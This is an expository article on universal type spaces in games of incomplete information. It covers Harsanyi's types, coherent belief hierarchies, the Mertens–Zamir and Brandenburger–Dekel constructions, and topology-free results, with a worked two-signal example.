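# Universal type spaces and the Aumann–Heifetz critique of their use in analysing games of incomplete information

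## Games in which players do not know each other's beliefs

In a game of incomplete information, some players are unsure of basic facts, such as how much the others value the possible outcomes. They form beliefs about these facts, about one another's beliefs, and so on without end. A universal type space is a single mathematical object that contains all such chains of belief. Game theorists have used it to work out what rational players can do, to study auctions, and to find out how much predictions depend on fine details of players' beliefs. They disagree about how much the object itself contributes. Readers take Robert Aumann and Aviad Heifetz to argue, in a 2002 handbook chapter, that a universal type space gives no insight by itself.

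Ordinary type spaces, which are much simpler than universal ones, came first. The economist John Harsanyi introduced them in the 1960s to get around an obstacle that had prevented almost all work on games of incomplete information.

### The regress

Before Harsanyi, game theorists mostly studied games of complete information, in which every player knows the rules, the available strategies and everyone's payoffs. Poker is one of these games because, although a player cannot see the other hands, she knows the deck and the stakes, and she knows that the others know them too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, saw no way to do without the assumption of complete information. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, quotes their view that players must be "completely informed about the physical characteristics of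 the situation in which they operate".

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this restriction "a major analytical deficiency", since people in real economic, political and military conflicts often lack such information. He thought the theory had stalled because players' beliefs about each other form an infinite regress. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. Firm 1's best price depends on what firm 2 will charge, which depends on firm 2's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about those costs. Harsanyi called this a first-order expectation. Firm 2's price also depends on what it thinks about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief, which is a second-order expectation. Firm 2 faces the same problem, so firm 1 must also consider what firm 2 thinks firm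 1 thinks, and so on with no natural place to stop. With n players, each must form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones.

If beliefs are probabilities, a second-order belief is a probability distribution over probability distributions, and a third-order belief is a distribution over second-order beliefs. Harsanyi noted that Aumann had already shown how to define such beliefs properly, but he objected that any model built on the whole sequence would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome". The standard methods for solving games required a game with known payoffs, which the regress did not provide.

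### Types

Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that the standard methods could handle. In the price example, he imagined four chance events before the firms choose. Two determine each firm's costs and resources, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. As in poker, both firms know the joint probabilities of all four events, but each sees only the outcomes that concern itself. Harsanyi called each possible combination of a firm's costs, resources and information a "type" of that firm.

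The same trick handles ignorance about things other than payoffs, such as which strategies a player has, by turning it into ignorance about payoffs. If a general does not know whether the enemy has a certain weapon, Harsanyi would model the enemy as having the weapon in every case, but give the enemy a very low payoff for using it in the cases where the enemy does not really have it.

Harsanyi acknowledged that the lottery is a fiction and that it is unrealistic to picture a player who exists for a while before learning his own characteristics. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, separates two situations that the same mathematics describes. In one, a chance move really happens and the players see different parts of its result. In the other, which he calls "genuine" incomplete information, there is no chance move and the players just have different beliefs. In the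 second situation, it is much less clear that it makes sense to derive everyone's beliefs from a single distribution, called a common prior, as a later section discusses.

The definition that theorists now use leaves the lottery out. For two players, a type space consists of

- a set Θ of states of nature, each a full description of the basic facts the players are unsure of;
- a set of types for each player, T₁ and T₂;
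- for each type t₁ of player 1, a probability distribution β₁(t₁) over pairs (θ, t₂), where θ is a state of nature and t₂ is a type of player 2, and likewise β₂(t₂) for each type of player 2.

Each player knows her own type. A type is a label paired with a probability distribution over the other player's types. Each of those types has its own distribution, so a belief about the other player's type is also a belief about that player's beliefs.

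Each type therefore determines a belief hierarchy, which consists of the player's belief about the state of nature, her joint belief about the state and the other player's first-order belief, and so on through every order. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) insist that the hierarchies are the real objects and types are a device for writing them down, because an observer could in principle elicit a player's beliefs by offering her bets but could not learn from them which label a modeller has given her.

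### An example with two signals

Suppose the state of nature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of two players gets a private signal, which is high with probability 0.8 if the state is 1 and low with probability 0.8 if the state is 0. The two signals are independent given the state. A player with a high signal is type h, and a player with a low signal is type ℓ.

A player of type h gives state 1 probability 0.8. If the state is 1, the other player is also of type h with probability 0.8, so "state 1, other is h" gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "state 1, other is ℓ" gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the state is 0, the other player is of type h with probability 0.2, so "state 0, other is h" gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and "state 0, other is ℓ" gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The same steps for type ℓ complete the table.

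| | State 1, other is h | State 1, other is ℓ | State 0, other is h | State 0, other is ℓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type h | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Type ℓ | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

These eight numbers fully specify the type space. Summing over the other player's types gives the first-order beliefs, in which type h assigns probability 0.8 to state 1 and type ℓ assigns it 0.2. Summing over states gives the probability that a player of type h assigns to the other player being type h, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

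For second-order beliefs, replace each label in the column headings with the first-order belief that goes with it. A player of type h then gives

- 0.64 to "the state is 1 and the other gives state 1 probability 0.8";
- 0.16 to "the state is 1 and the other gives state 1 probability 0.2";
- 0.04 to "the state is 0 and the other gives state 1 probability 0.8";
- 0.16 to "the state is 0 and the other gives state 1 probability 0.2".

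Replacing the label h with the second-order belief (0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.16) and ℓ with (0.16, 0.04, 0.16, 0.64) gives the third-order beliefs. The probabilities in the table do not change. Manea, in *Bayesian Games* (lecture notes from 2016), gives the general rule that the probability of a state together with some belief of the other player is the sum of the probabilities of that state with every type that holds the belief. Repeating the substitution gives all higher orders.

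A player of type h assigns probability 0.8 to state 1. She expects the other player to assign it 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608, and she expects the other player's estimate of the probability she herself assigns to be about 0.539. At each order, the distance from one half shrinks to 36 percent of its previous value. A player can therefore be fairly confident about the state but have almost no confidence about beliefs far up the hierarchy.

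A player's second-order belief must be a joint distribution over the state and the other player's belief. A player of type h gives probability 0.8 to state 1, 0.68 to the other player being type h, and 0.64 to both. The first two numbers do not determine the third. Multiplying them gives 0.544, which is too low because both players' signals depend on the same state. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives a further reason for using joint beliefs in models where the players are unsure of each other's actions. To say that player 1 thinks player 2 is rational, we must match each action player 1 expects with a belief that would justify it, and separate lists of likely actions and likely beliefs do not show which goes with which.

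### Equilibrium among types

A type space becomes a Bayesian game once it comes with actions and payoffs. A strategy in such a game is a rule that assigns an action to each type. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type's action maximises that type's expected payoff given the other strategies. For player 1 of type t₁, with player 2 following the rule s₂, the quantity to maximise over actions a₁ is

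Σ β₁(t₁)(θ, t₂) × u₁(θ, a₁, s₂(t₂)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff and the sum runs over all states θ and all types t₂. One can also think of each type as a separate player. A Bayesian equilibrium is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium among the types, meaning that none of them could do better by changing its action alone. Harsanyi credited a picture of this kind to Reinhard Selten.

To illustrate, suppose each player in the two-signal example chooses whether to invest. Investing pays 2 if the state is 1 and the other player also invests, and loses 3 otherwise. Staying out pays 0. Investing is therefore worthwhile only if the player assigns a probability above 0.6 to both conditions holding.

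A player of type ℓ assigns state 1 a probability of only 0.2, so she stays out whatever the other player does. A player of type h succeeds by investing only if the state is 1 and the other player is also an h who invests. If the other player invests when of type h, this has probability 0.64. Investing then has an expected payoff of 0.64 × 2 − 0.36 × 3 = 0.20, so a player of type h invests too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to invest if h and stay out if ℓ. It is also an equilibrium for neither player ever to invest, because investing alone always loses money. Using the product 0.544 instead of the joint probability 0.64 would give an expected payoff of −0.28 and make the first equilibrium seem impossible.

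### Common belief and belief-closed subspaces

A group has a common belief in something when everyone is certain of it (assigns it probability one), everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on through all orders.

Suppose both players in the example have high signals. Each thinks state 1 is likely, but they do not commonly believe that they both think so, since each assigns a probability of only 0.68 to the other being type h. They do commonly believe that each player's probability for state 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2, because every type in the table has one of those two first-order beliefs and is certain that the other player is one of the types in the table.

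A belief-closed subspace is a part of a type space whose types are all certain that the others' types lie in that part. The whole table is belief-closed because each type in it is certain that the other player's type is also in it. No smaller part of the table is belief-closed. The part that contains only type h for each player is not, because a player of type h assigns probability 0.32 to the other player's being type ℓ. Even if the signals were right 99 percent of the time, she would still assign about 2 percent to ℓ. The table splits into two belief-closed parts only if the signals are perfect, one with the two h types and the other with the two ℓ types. In the part with the h types, the players commonly believe that the state is 1.

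Belief-closed subspaces also show why theorists speak of common belief rather than common knowledge. Suppose player 1 has an additional type, an expert e, who has seen that the state is 1 and assigns probability 0.8 to player 2 being type h and 0.2 to type ℓ. Player 2's beliefs are unchanged, so both of player 2's types assign the expert probability zero, and the original four types are still belief-closed within the larger type space. But if player 1 is in fact the expert, player 2 is certain of something false, namely that player 1's probability for state 1 is 0.8 or 0.2. Player 2 is also certain that this false claim is common belief between the two players.

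### What Harsanyi's device leaves open

A type always generates a belief hierarchy. Near the start of *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, Mertens and Zamir (1985) ask whether every belief hierarchy also comes from a type. The answer matters to anyone who uses types as shorthand, because results proved with types would omit any beliefs that types could not express.

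A hierarchy is coherent when its higher-order beliefs agree with its lower-order ones. A hierarchy that gives state 1 probability 0.8 at the first order but implies a probability of 0.7 at the second is incoherent. No type has such a hierarchy, because both numbers would have to come from the same distribution. Siniscalchi points out that a type is also certain that the other player is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, since the other player is a type as well. A hierarchy that meets all these requirements is still an infinite list of beliefs, each of finite order, and it is not obvious that one distribution over states and the other player's types can reproduce the whole list. Mertens and Zamir proved that it can, under conditions that the next section sets out.

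The other open question is whether an analyst who picks one small type space assumes something that the players need not believe. Analysts normally treat the model they write down as common knowledge among the players. Battigalli makes this assumption explicitly, though informally, and Morris quotes Aumann's 1987 remark that without it "the analysis" is "incoherent". The assumption is strong for the two-signal table, because it requires both players to be sure that the signals are right exactly 80 percent of the time, and to be sure that the other is sure. The table has no row for a player 2 who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that player 1 is the expert.

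Morris thinks economists have lost sight of this. He says Harsanyi showed how to drop common knowledge assumptions, and economists then brought them back by working with small, simple type spaces. One of his examples is independent types, which he equates with common knowledge of first-order beliefs. Suppose a modeller treats two bidders' values for a painting as independent draws from a known distribution. A bidder then learns nothing about her rival's value from her own, so all her types hold the same belief about it, and the rival knows that belief. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) make the same complaint about mechanism design, the part of economics that devises rules for auctions, votes and other institutions. They say its literature "assumes too much common knowledge", and they respond by studying richer type spaces.

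Small type spaces have a reasonable defence. Mertens and Zamir observe that in an actual situation all the players will typically rule out many conceivable combinations of states and beliefs, and that only a belief-closed part then matters. If the two players watched someone test the signals in front of them both, the small table may describe them well. But this defence depends on facts about the players that the table does not contain. Dekel and Siniscalchi, who use small type spaces freely for examples, agree that any type space smaller than the one containing all hierarchies implicitly restricts beliefs.

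Enlarging the table by hand does not remove the problem. A modeller can add a row for the player 2 who suspects that player 1 is an expert, but must then decide what player 1 thinks about that suspicion. If all of player 1's types give it probability zero, the new table again excludes some beliefs. If some of them give it a positive probability, the same question arises one order higher. A type space that already contained every coherent hierarchy would end this regress, and Morris describes its appeal in these terms, saying that with it "we can dispense with common knowledge assumptions".

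## How Mertens and Zamir built a space of all belief hierarchies

Mertens and Zamir built such a type space in 1985. They started with only a set of states of nature and a number of players, and constructed from these a set T of types. Apart from relabelling, T is identical to the set of all probability distributions over states of nature and the other players' types. Each type in T therefore amounts to a belief about the state of nature and the other players' types, as Harsanyi wanted, and every such belief belongs to some type in T.

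In *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993), Brandenburger and Dekel reached an equivalent result by what they call an "elementary construction". It uses a standard theorem about random sequences and is easier to follow than Mertens and Zamir's. Oyama (2015), under the same title, lays out its steps for two players.

### The orders of belief

Δ(X) denotes the set of all probability distributions on a set X. A player's first-order belief is a member of Δ(Θ), where Θ is the set of states of nature. If the only states are 0 and 1, this belief is given by the probability of state 1, a number between 0 and 1, so Δ(Θ) is a line segment.

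Her second-order belief is about the state and the other player's first-order belief together. Each possibility is a state paired with a point on the segment, so the possibilities form two parallel segments, one for each state. A second-order belief is a probability distribution over these two segments. In the two-signal example, type h's four second-order probabilities are at the points 0.8 and 0.2 on each segment.

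The general rule uses × for the set of all pairs:

- X₀ = Θ
- X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀)
- X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁)
- and so on, with Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁) at every step.

A belief of order k, written δₖ, is a distribution on Xₖ₋₁, and a belief hierarchy is an infinite list (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …). A first-order belief about two states can be described by one number, but a distribution over a segment can take infinitely many. As Mertens and Zamir point out, the final space is therefore very large even when Θ is finite.

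### Why the beliefs must be joint

A hierarchy records how a player thinks the state and the other player's beliefs are correlated. A simpler version would list separately her belief about the state, her belief about his belief about the state, and her belief about his belief about hers, without recording these correlations. To see what this would lose in the two-signal example, suppose we replace each number in the original table with the product of the two separate probabilities.

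| | State 1, other is h | State 1, other is ℓ | State 0, other is h | State 0, other is ℓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type h | 0.544 | 0.256 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
| Type ℓ | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.256 | 0.544 |

Type h still assigns probability 0.8 to state 1 and 0.68 to the other player being type h, and type ℓ's separate probabilities are also unchanged. The simplified hierarchies are therefore the same for both tables at every order. But in the investment game, players of type h can invest in equilibrium only with the original table.

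Dekel and Siniscalchi give an example in which the players are unsure of each other's actions. Two players each choose heads or tails and want to match. Player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose either. She also thinks he is certain of what she will choose, and is equally likely to expect heads or tails. These two beliefs don't determine whether she thinks he is rational. They are consistent with her thinking that he always chooses what he expects from her, which would be rational, or that he always chooses the opposite, which would not.

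### From a coherent list to a single distribution

A second-order belief is a joint belief that is partly about the state, so it contains a first-order belief. In general, δₖ₊₁ contains a belief of order k. Coherence means that summing δₖ₊₁ over the part that is new at order k + 1 gives δₖ. For type h, for example, 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.

Each δₖ covers only finitely many orders of the other player's beliefs, but a type needs one distribution that covers them all. Kolmogorov's extension theorem, from probability theory, gives this distribution.

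Coin tosses illustrate the theorem. If we know the probabilities for the first toss, for the first two tosses, for the first three, and so on, and each of these distributions agrees with the one before, then exactly one distribution over infinite sequences of tosses fits them all. In a belief hierarchy, the sequence consists of the state of nature, the other player's first-order belief, his second-order belief, and so on. Since δₖ is a distribution over the first k items, coherence is exactly the agreement that the theorem requires. Each coherent hierarchy therefore determines a single distribution over Θ × H₀, where H₀ is the set of all hierarchies, coherent or not.

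There is only one such distribution because the probabilities of events that involve finitely many items determine all the others, as *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) notes in restating the construction. Conversely, any distribution over Θ × H₀ gives a distribution over the first item, the first two and so on, and the resulting list is always coherent. Coherent hierarchies and distributions over Θ × H₀ therefore correspond one to one.

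For type h, the original table already shows the combined distribution. At each order k, δₖ assigns probability 0.64 to state 1 together with the first k − 1 orders of an h type's hierarchy, so the combined distribution assigns 0.64 to state 1 together with the entire hierarchy.

The theorem is more useful when there is no table to start from. Suppose a player assigns probability p₁ to state 1. She is certain that the other player assigns it p₂, certain that he is certain that she assigns it p₃, and so on. Any such list of numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent. The distribution it determines gives state 1 probability p₁ and makes her certain that the other player's list is p₂, p₃, p₄, and so on. If the numbers never settle into a repeating pattern, no finite type space contains her hierarchy, because the chain of types in a finite space must eventually repeat.

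### Common belief in coherence

A coherent player can still think that the other player might be incoherent. She might, for example, think there is a 10 percent chance that he assigns state 1 a probability of 0.8 in his first-order belief and 0.7 in his second-order belief. Her own hierarchy determines a distribution, but the incoherent hierarchy she considers possible does not, so we cannot say what a player with that hierarchy believes about her hierarchy. A type space cannot contain her, because every type in it must be certain that the other player is also one of its types.

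Brandenburger and Dekel therefore remove hierarchies in rounds. H₁ is the set of coherent hierarchies. H₂ is the set of hierarchies in H₁ held by players who are certain that the other player's hierarchy is in H₁. H₃ is the set of those in H₂ held by players who are certain that it is in H₂, and so on. T is the set of hierarchies that remain after every round, which are those of players who are coherent and have a common belief in coherence.

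It remains to show that the types in T are certain of T itself, and not just of each of the sets H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on. This follows from a basic property of probability. If a player assigns probability one to each item in a list of events, she assigns probability one to all of them holding together, even when the list is infinite. A survivor is certain that the other player passes round one, certain that he passes round two, and so on, so she is certain that he passes them all. In the other direction, any distribution over Θ × T belongs to some coherent hierarchy by the extension step, and that hierarchy survives every round because it is certain of T. With two players, this gives

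T ≅ Δ(Θ × T),

where ≅ means that the two sides match one to one and that the match is continuous in both directions. With n players, the right-hand side becomes Δ(Θ × Tⁿ⁻¹).

The match is one to one, so different types in T hold different beliefs about the state and the other player's type. It also covers the whole right-hand side, so every possible belief of this kind belongs to some type. Game theorists call a type space with this second property complete. Siniscalchi observes that completeness is often the property they want from a universal type space when they use it to study what rational players will do.

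The formula can hold even though no set can be matched one to one with the set of all its subsets, because distributions on T need not outnumber the points of T as subsets do. When Θ is the kind of space that Brandenburger and Dekel assume, a distribution is fixed by the probabilities of countably many events, and T has enough points to match all these distributions.

Continuity requires a definition of when two beliefs are close. Under the usual definition, two distributions are close if every bounded continuous function has nearly the same average under both. A player who is certain that the other's probability for state 1 is 0.8 therefore has a belief close to that of a player who is certain that it is 0.801, even though they are certain of different values. Two hierarchies are close if their beliefs are close at each of the first several orders. This definition puts little weight on very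 high orders, which matters for approximation.

### Compact spaces and Polish spaces

Mertens and Zamir impose coherence differently, by admitting only coherent beliefs at each order as they build the space. No player therefore considers an incoherent opponent, and there are no incoherent beliefs to remove afterwards. They also include each player's own beliefs among the things she has beliefs about, and require her to be certain of them.

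Mertens and Zamir have to show that every list that is coherent up to order k has a coherent continuation at order k + 1. Otherwise, the space of complete hierarchies could be smaller than intended, or even empty. They prove that a continuation always exists, but their argument is abstract and does not construct one. Heifetz constructs one explicitly in *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*. Suppose we know only that a player assigns state 1 probability 0.8. Pick any state, such as 0. Let her be certain that the other player is certain of state 0, then certain that he is certain that she is certain of state 0, and so on. Few real people would think like this, but the list is coherent and agrees with the initial belief.

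Heifetz later wrote the critical chapter with Aumann. This paper comes from his master's thesis and extends the construction to more kinds of sets Θ than either original version covered.

Mertens and Zamir assume that Θ is compact. Roughly, a compact space, such as a closed interval, is one whose points cannot run off to infinity or towards a missing edge. If Θ is compact, so are the set of distributions on it and each later set in the construction. Compactness guarantees that the limit of all the sets is not empty, and it lets Mertens and Zamir carry out the extension step without Kolmogorov's theorem. They consider the assumption mild, because the set of all payoff functions with values between 0 and 1 is compact.

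Brandenburger and Dekel assume instead that Θ is a Polish space, or complete separable metric space. Such a space has a distance between points and no missing limits, and some countable set of its points includes points arbitrarily close to every point in the space. ("Complete" means something different in "complete type space".) The distributions on a Polish space form another Polish space, and so do sequences of points taken from Polish spaces, so the space at every order is Polish, as Kolmogorov's theorem requires.

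Neither assumption implies the other. If a rival's cost could be any real number, Θ is Polish but not compact. The set of all payoff functions on a continuum of outcomes is compact but not Polish, because no metric generates its topology. Heifetz describes a simple case that neither version covers. Two players are unsure of a number between 0 and 1, and they learn from a public signal that it lies in some subset of that range. If the subset consists of the rational numbers in the range, it is neither compact nor Polish.

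Heifetz's version allows any space in which every two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, as long as the players' beliefs are regular, meaning that almost all of any event's probability lies in a compact subset of it. He could not drop regularity because the extension step can fail without it, as an earlier counterexample by Andersen and Jessen shows. He found it "quite surprising" that a result apparently about probability should depend on topology. However, he and Samet later found a universal type space that does not require topology.

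Siniscalchi lists two constructions of such a space that preceded Mertens and Zamir's, both from 1979, by Armbruster and Böge and by Böge and Eisele. Böge and Eisele (1979), in *On solutions of Bayesian games*, call theirs the "system of complete reflections" and cite work Armbruster had done in Heidelberg from 1975. According to Mertens and Zamir, this group was mainly interested in equilibria, so it counted the players' strategy choices among the things they are unsure of. The construction works equally well when Θ includes strategies. For example, Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, uses a universal type space in which all the beliefs are ultimately about strategies.

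### Where small type spaces sit in the large one

Any type in any type space generates a hierarchy by the substitution used for the two-signal table. This hierarchy is coherent and satisfies common belief in coherence, so it is a point of T. The map from the type space to T that sends each type to its hierarchy is belief-preserving, meaning that it keeps every type's beliefs intact. It is the only such map, because a belief-preserving map cannot change a type's hierarchy and only one point of T has that hierarchy.

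Theorists call a type space universal if every type space of its class has exactly one belief-preserving map into it. The class depends on the version, and Brandenburger and Dekel use type spaces whose sets are Polish and in which beliefs vary continuously with types. The map sends different types with the same hierarchy, called redundant types, to the same point, so Mertens and Zamir claim an exact copy inside T only for type spaces without redundant types.

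The two-signal table has two types for each player and occupies two points of T, one with first-order belief 0.8 and the other with 0.2. The players' positions are symmetrical, so player 1's type h and player 2's type h are the same point. A full description of the situation, which Mertens and Zamir call a state of the world, consists of a state of nature and a type for each player, so the example covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points of Θ × T × T. These eight points form a belief-closed subspace, because in each of them both players are certain that the true state of the world is one of the eight.

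If the signals were right 81 percent of the time, the types would be two different points of T, with first-order beliefs 0.81 and 0.19. Every accuracy between 50 and 100 percent has its own pair. Each type assigns zero probability to the types in other pairs, which is how the universal space represents the original table's assumption that the accuracy is common knowledge. A game of complete information needs only one point of T, the type who is certain of the true state, certain that the other player is certain of it, and so on.

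Adding the expert from the previous section, who has seen that the state is 1, gives player 1 a third point and leaves the other points unchanged, because nobody's beliefs refer to the expert. Economists use models with this structure. For example, Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, study a seller of data whose less informed rivals are certain that everyone has seen only the public data.

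The universal space also contains a type of player 2 who suspects that player 1 is the expert. This type's beliefs are those of player 2's type h, with each probability multiplied by 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 placed on the state being 1 and player 1 being the expert. These beliefs are a distribution over Θ × T, so some type in T holds them. Any belief player 1 might have about this suspicion is also a distribution over Θ × T, so T contains a type with that belief. Two types whose beliefs refer to each other in a circle form a type space, so they are also represented in T.

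A modeller can also use a space between a small table and the whole space in size. Mertens and Zamir prove that any coherent set of restrictions on the first few orders of belief extends to a belief-closed subspace that satisfies them. For example, a modeller can require each firm's first-order beliefs to be correct about its own cost. In the resulting subspace, it is common belief that each firm knows its own cost, but a firm can still hold any beliefs about its rival's cost.

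### Approximation by finite type spaces

Most applied work assumes finitely many types, but even the smallest belief-closed subspace containing a given player's type may be infinite. Mertens and Zamir prove that if a belief-closed subspace contains its limit points, finite belief-closed subspaces can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

When Θ has a distance, the theorem says the following. Choose a number of orders, such as 20, and a tolerance. There is then a finite belief-closed subspace such that

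- every point of the original subspace is within the tolerance of some point of the finite one, at all of the first 20 orders;
- every point of the finite subspace is within the tolerance of some point of the original one, at the same orders.

Without the first condition, the finite subspace could omit some of the original beliefs, and without the second, it could contain beliefs that resemble none of them. When both hold, the finite subspace is close to the original in the Hausdorff sense.

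To see how the proof works, suppose each player's signal is a number between 0 and 1 and that players with similar signals have similar beliefs. We can divide the range into 100 short intervals and choose one signal to represent each. For each player with a representative signal, we take the probability she gave to the other player's signal being in an interval and assign it all to that interval's representative. This produces a type space with 100 types for each player.

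The representatives' hierarchies have now changed, because everyone they have beliefs about has been replaced. Mertens and Zamir deal with this problem by induction on the order of beliefs. If the replacement hardly changes beliefs up to order k, it hardly changes beliefs at order k + 1 either, because those are distributions over the state and lower-order beliefs. With short enough intervals, the error stays within the tolerance for as many orders as the modeller chose.

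A finite approximation that is close to the original hierarchy at low orders may not stay close at higher orders. For the player whose hierarchy is the list p₁, p₂, p₃, …, a modeller can keep the first 20 numbers, repeat the twentieth forever, and represent the new list with 21 types. The new list matches the original exactly through order 20, but at order 21 the original number might be 0 and the substitute 1. Mertens and Zamir say only that the theorem provides "some justification" for assuming finitely many states of the world. I would state the condition on that justification more strongly than they do.

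A finite type space is a safe substitute only when beliefs of very high order have little effect on what players do, and in some games their effect is large.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem shows that Harsanyi's shorthand covers every coherent hierarchy with common belief in coherence. Whatever holds for every type in T therefore holds for all of these hierarchies, so an analyst can reason about types without accidentally excluding any of them. Siniscalchi notes that authors could in principle state assumptions about players directly as restrictions on their hierarchies, but that in practice most state them in a type space.

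The theorem also removes most of the worry about treating the model as common knowledge. In the universal space, a type's hierarchy determines its belief, so a player who knows the whole space learns nothing from it about her actual opponent.

The modeller still chooses Θ, and T cannot represent a player who thinks of a possibility outside Θ. The construction also assumes that players have precise probabilities at every order. Heifetz and Kets (2011) construct a larger type space that includes players who reason only to a finite depth. The Mertens–Zamir space is the part of it in which there is common belief that everyone reasons to infinite depth.

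The theorem does not determine which of these types real players are likely to be. After the construction, Mertens and Zamir remark that they have said nothing yet about "what is the actual state of the world". They then ask, as a separate question, when the players' beliefs could come from a common prior.

T also does not predict what anyone will do. It depends only on Θ and the number of players, so Mertens and Zamir have to add actions and payoffs before they can define an equilibrium. Even then, a player's position in T may not determine her choice. In the investment game, a player of type h has the same position in T in both equilibria, but she invests in one and stays out in the other.

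## Universal spaces without topology, and settings where none exists

The constructions in the previous section need topology to turn each coherent hierarchy into a single distribution. Probability theory needs only a measurable space, which is a set with a collection of its subsets, called events, that can have probabilities. The distribution must be countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs.

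Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, proved that a universal type space exists for any measurable space Θ of states of nature. They had to construct it differently from the earlier topological versions, because without topology some coherent hierarchies of beliefs do not determine a probability distribution over Θ and the other players' hierarchies.

### Collecting hierarchies from type spaces

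Unlike Mertens and Zamir, who start from coherence, Heifetz and Samet start from the type spaces. They let T* be the set of all hierarchies that belong to some type in some type space over Θ. The two-signal table contributes two hierarchies to T*, and the version whose signals are right 81 percent of the time contributes two more.

Each hierarchy in T* needs a distribution over states of nature and the other player's hierarchies. To construct it, Heifetz and Samet take a type that has the hierarchy. That type has a distribution over states of nature and the other player's types in its own type space, and replacing each of those types with its hierarchy gives a distribution over Θ × T*. The new distribution is countably additive because the original is, so they don't need an extension theorem.

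Two types with the same hierarchy give the same borrowed distribution, even if they come from different type spaces. The hierarchy specifies the probability of every event that involves finitely many orders of belief, and these probabilities determine all the others.

As with T, the only belief-preserving map from a type space into T* sends each type to its hierarchy. The universal type space is also unique, apart from relabelling. Any two universal type spaces would map into each other. Going from one to the other and back would be a belief-preserving map from a universal type space to itself, and the only such map leaves every type unchanged.

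Heifetz and Samet point out that their proof also works for non-additive beliefs, as long as an event never gets less weight than one it contains and beliefs are continuous, meaning that if a sequence of events grows or shrinks towards a limit, the weights approach the weight of that limit. Ganguli and Heifetz (2012), in *Universal interactive preferences*, extend the method to players described by preferences instead of probabilities. For example, a player might compare options by one criterion and use a second only to break ties. These preferences are not continuous, but a universal space still exists if each criterion is.

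### A coherent hierarchy that is not a type

Every hierarchy in T* is coherent, but T* can leave out some coherent hierarchies. In *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) construct such a hierarchy, which no type in any type space can have.

They start from Andersen and Jessen's counterexample to extending distributions without topology. It uses a shrinking sequence of sets A₀, A₁, A₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1. No number belongs to all of the sets, but each set is spread so thoroughly over the interval that we can define a uniform distribution on it. For each n, we draw a number uniformly from Aₙ and write it down n + 1 times. Since the number belongs to all the earlier sets too, we can treat the entries as coming from A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ in turn. The distributions for short lists agree with those for longer ones, as coherence requires.

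But no distribution over infinite lists agrees with all of them. Such a distribution would have to assign probability one to the first two entries being equal, to the first three being equal, and so on, and therefore to all the entries being equal. This is impossible because no number belongs to every Aₙ.

Heifetz and Samet turn this into a belief hierarchy by letting each state of nature be an infinite list of numbers, with one number from each set in turn. Call the actual state s₀. Player 1 thinks that player 2 is certain of some state s₁, certain that player 1 is certain of some state s₂, and so on. Player 1 does not know which states these are, but she is certain that the first number in s₀ equals the second number in s₁, which equals the third number in s₂, and so on up to any finite order. Her beliefs are coherent at each of these orders, but a type with this hierarchy would have to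 be certain of all the equalities together, which is impossible.

The universal space is therefore only part of the set of coherent hierarchies in this case. Heifetz and Samet also show how to reach it by first removing the hierarchies that no countably additive distribution fits, then those whose distributions do not rule out the hierarchies already removed, and so on. This process may have to continue after all the finite rounds (1, 2, 3 and so on), whereas Brandenburger and Dekel's removal of incoherent opponents is complete by then.

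The example shows that a universal type space can exist even when some coherent hierarchies are not types. It has little bearing on applied work, where Θ is usually Polish and every coherent hierarchy is a type.

*Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (Pintér 2018), an unpublished working paper that goes back to at least 2012, seems to contradict this result. Pintér also uses measurable spaces without topology, but claims that the universal type space contains every hierarchy. He says the two results are compatible because he defines hierarchies more narrowly. In his hierarchies, players learn nothing new about the world by considering higher orders of belief, whereas he thinks they can in Heifetz and Samet's example. He also says that Heifetz and Samet make a mistake when they rearrange the sets in their construction.

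Pintér's explanation is hard to accept. He builds events about beliefs from statements that a player assigns an event at least probability p, as Heifetz and Samet do. The hierarchy he shows to be outside his space comes from a simplified example in which a state is a single number between 0 and 1. That set of states is Polish, so it could not have provided a counterexample. Heifetz and Samet avoided this problem by using lists of numbers from the sets Aₙ. Rearranging the entries of a list also causes no problem if one keeps track of them. Pintér's theorem could be true for a narrower class of hierarchies, but his definition does not seem to exclude the 1999 example.

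### Universal, complete and non-redundant

Authors use the word "universal" in different ways. Heifetz and Samet require only that every type space has exactly one belief-preserving map into the universal space. Guarino (2017), in *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems*, calls such a space "terminal". He reserves "universal" for a terminal space that is also non-redundant and complete, meaning that it has a type for every possible belief.

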